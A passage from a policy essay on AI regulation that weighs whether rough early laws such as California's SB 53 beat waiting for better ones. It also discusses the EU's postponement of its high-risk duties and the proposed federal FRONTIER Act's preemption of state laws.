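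The prediction about amendment was the least accurate. It was that rules shared by many parties would be hard to change, yet a parliament and 27 governments postponed the EU's high-risk duties within about six months of the Commission's proposal. Most of the parties wanted relief, and the duties were about to take effect. Shared rules may be easy to loosen but hard to tighten, since a stricter rule creates new losers who will resist it. The FRONTIER Act would write this imbalance into law by letting an official raise the threshold but not lower it.

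Biden's order doesn't fit the prediction about loosening either. Trump had not written it, and it had placed little burden on developers. He revoked it because he disagreed with it, which is the ordinary risk that the founders Moe describes try to guard against.

### Is a rough rule better than none?

Defenders of the early laws can accept most of these criticisms. AEI calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Legislators can require companies to publish a safety framework without knowing which safeguards will matter in 2030. They also learn from what companies publish, so a vague first law can make the next one better informed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published frameworks in state laws and bills, despite the federal government's opposition to state regulation.

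Another study from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the defenders some historical support. It found that Congress and the states often divided responsibility for earlier technologies in stages, as regulators experimented and companies adapted, and that Congress could respond quickly when states went too far. The best time for a federal override seemed to be after conflicting state laws had begun to multiply but before they were entrenched. By that standard, it is perhaps a little early to override three similar laws on frontier models.

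Trahan adds that California is still home to many of the world's leading AI companies after almost a year of SB 53. This shows that the law did not drive them out, though it requires little of them. For the same reason, the law's survival is little evidence of whether it has made anyone safer. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California carries out the law to influence AI regulation elsewhere, so details that officials settle now may spread as the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold did.

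The value of a rough rule depends mostly on whether it delays a better one. Suppose legislators can pass a rough law now that brings 4 units of benefit a year, while a better law worth 7 units a year will be ready in two years. Passing the rough law now brings 8 units before the better one is ready. If the rough law makes legislators complacent, or gives companies a reason to resist replacing it, the better law will arrive later, and each year of delay loses 3 units. The rough law is worth passing unless the delay exceeds about two years and eight months.

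By this test, SB 53 looks like a reasonable bet because its duties are light and California must review its definitions every year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is riskier. Its duties are stronger, but it would permanently prevent states from creating better rules.
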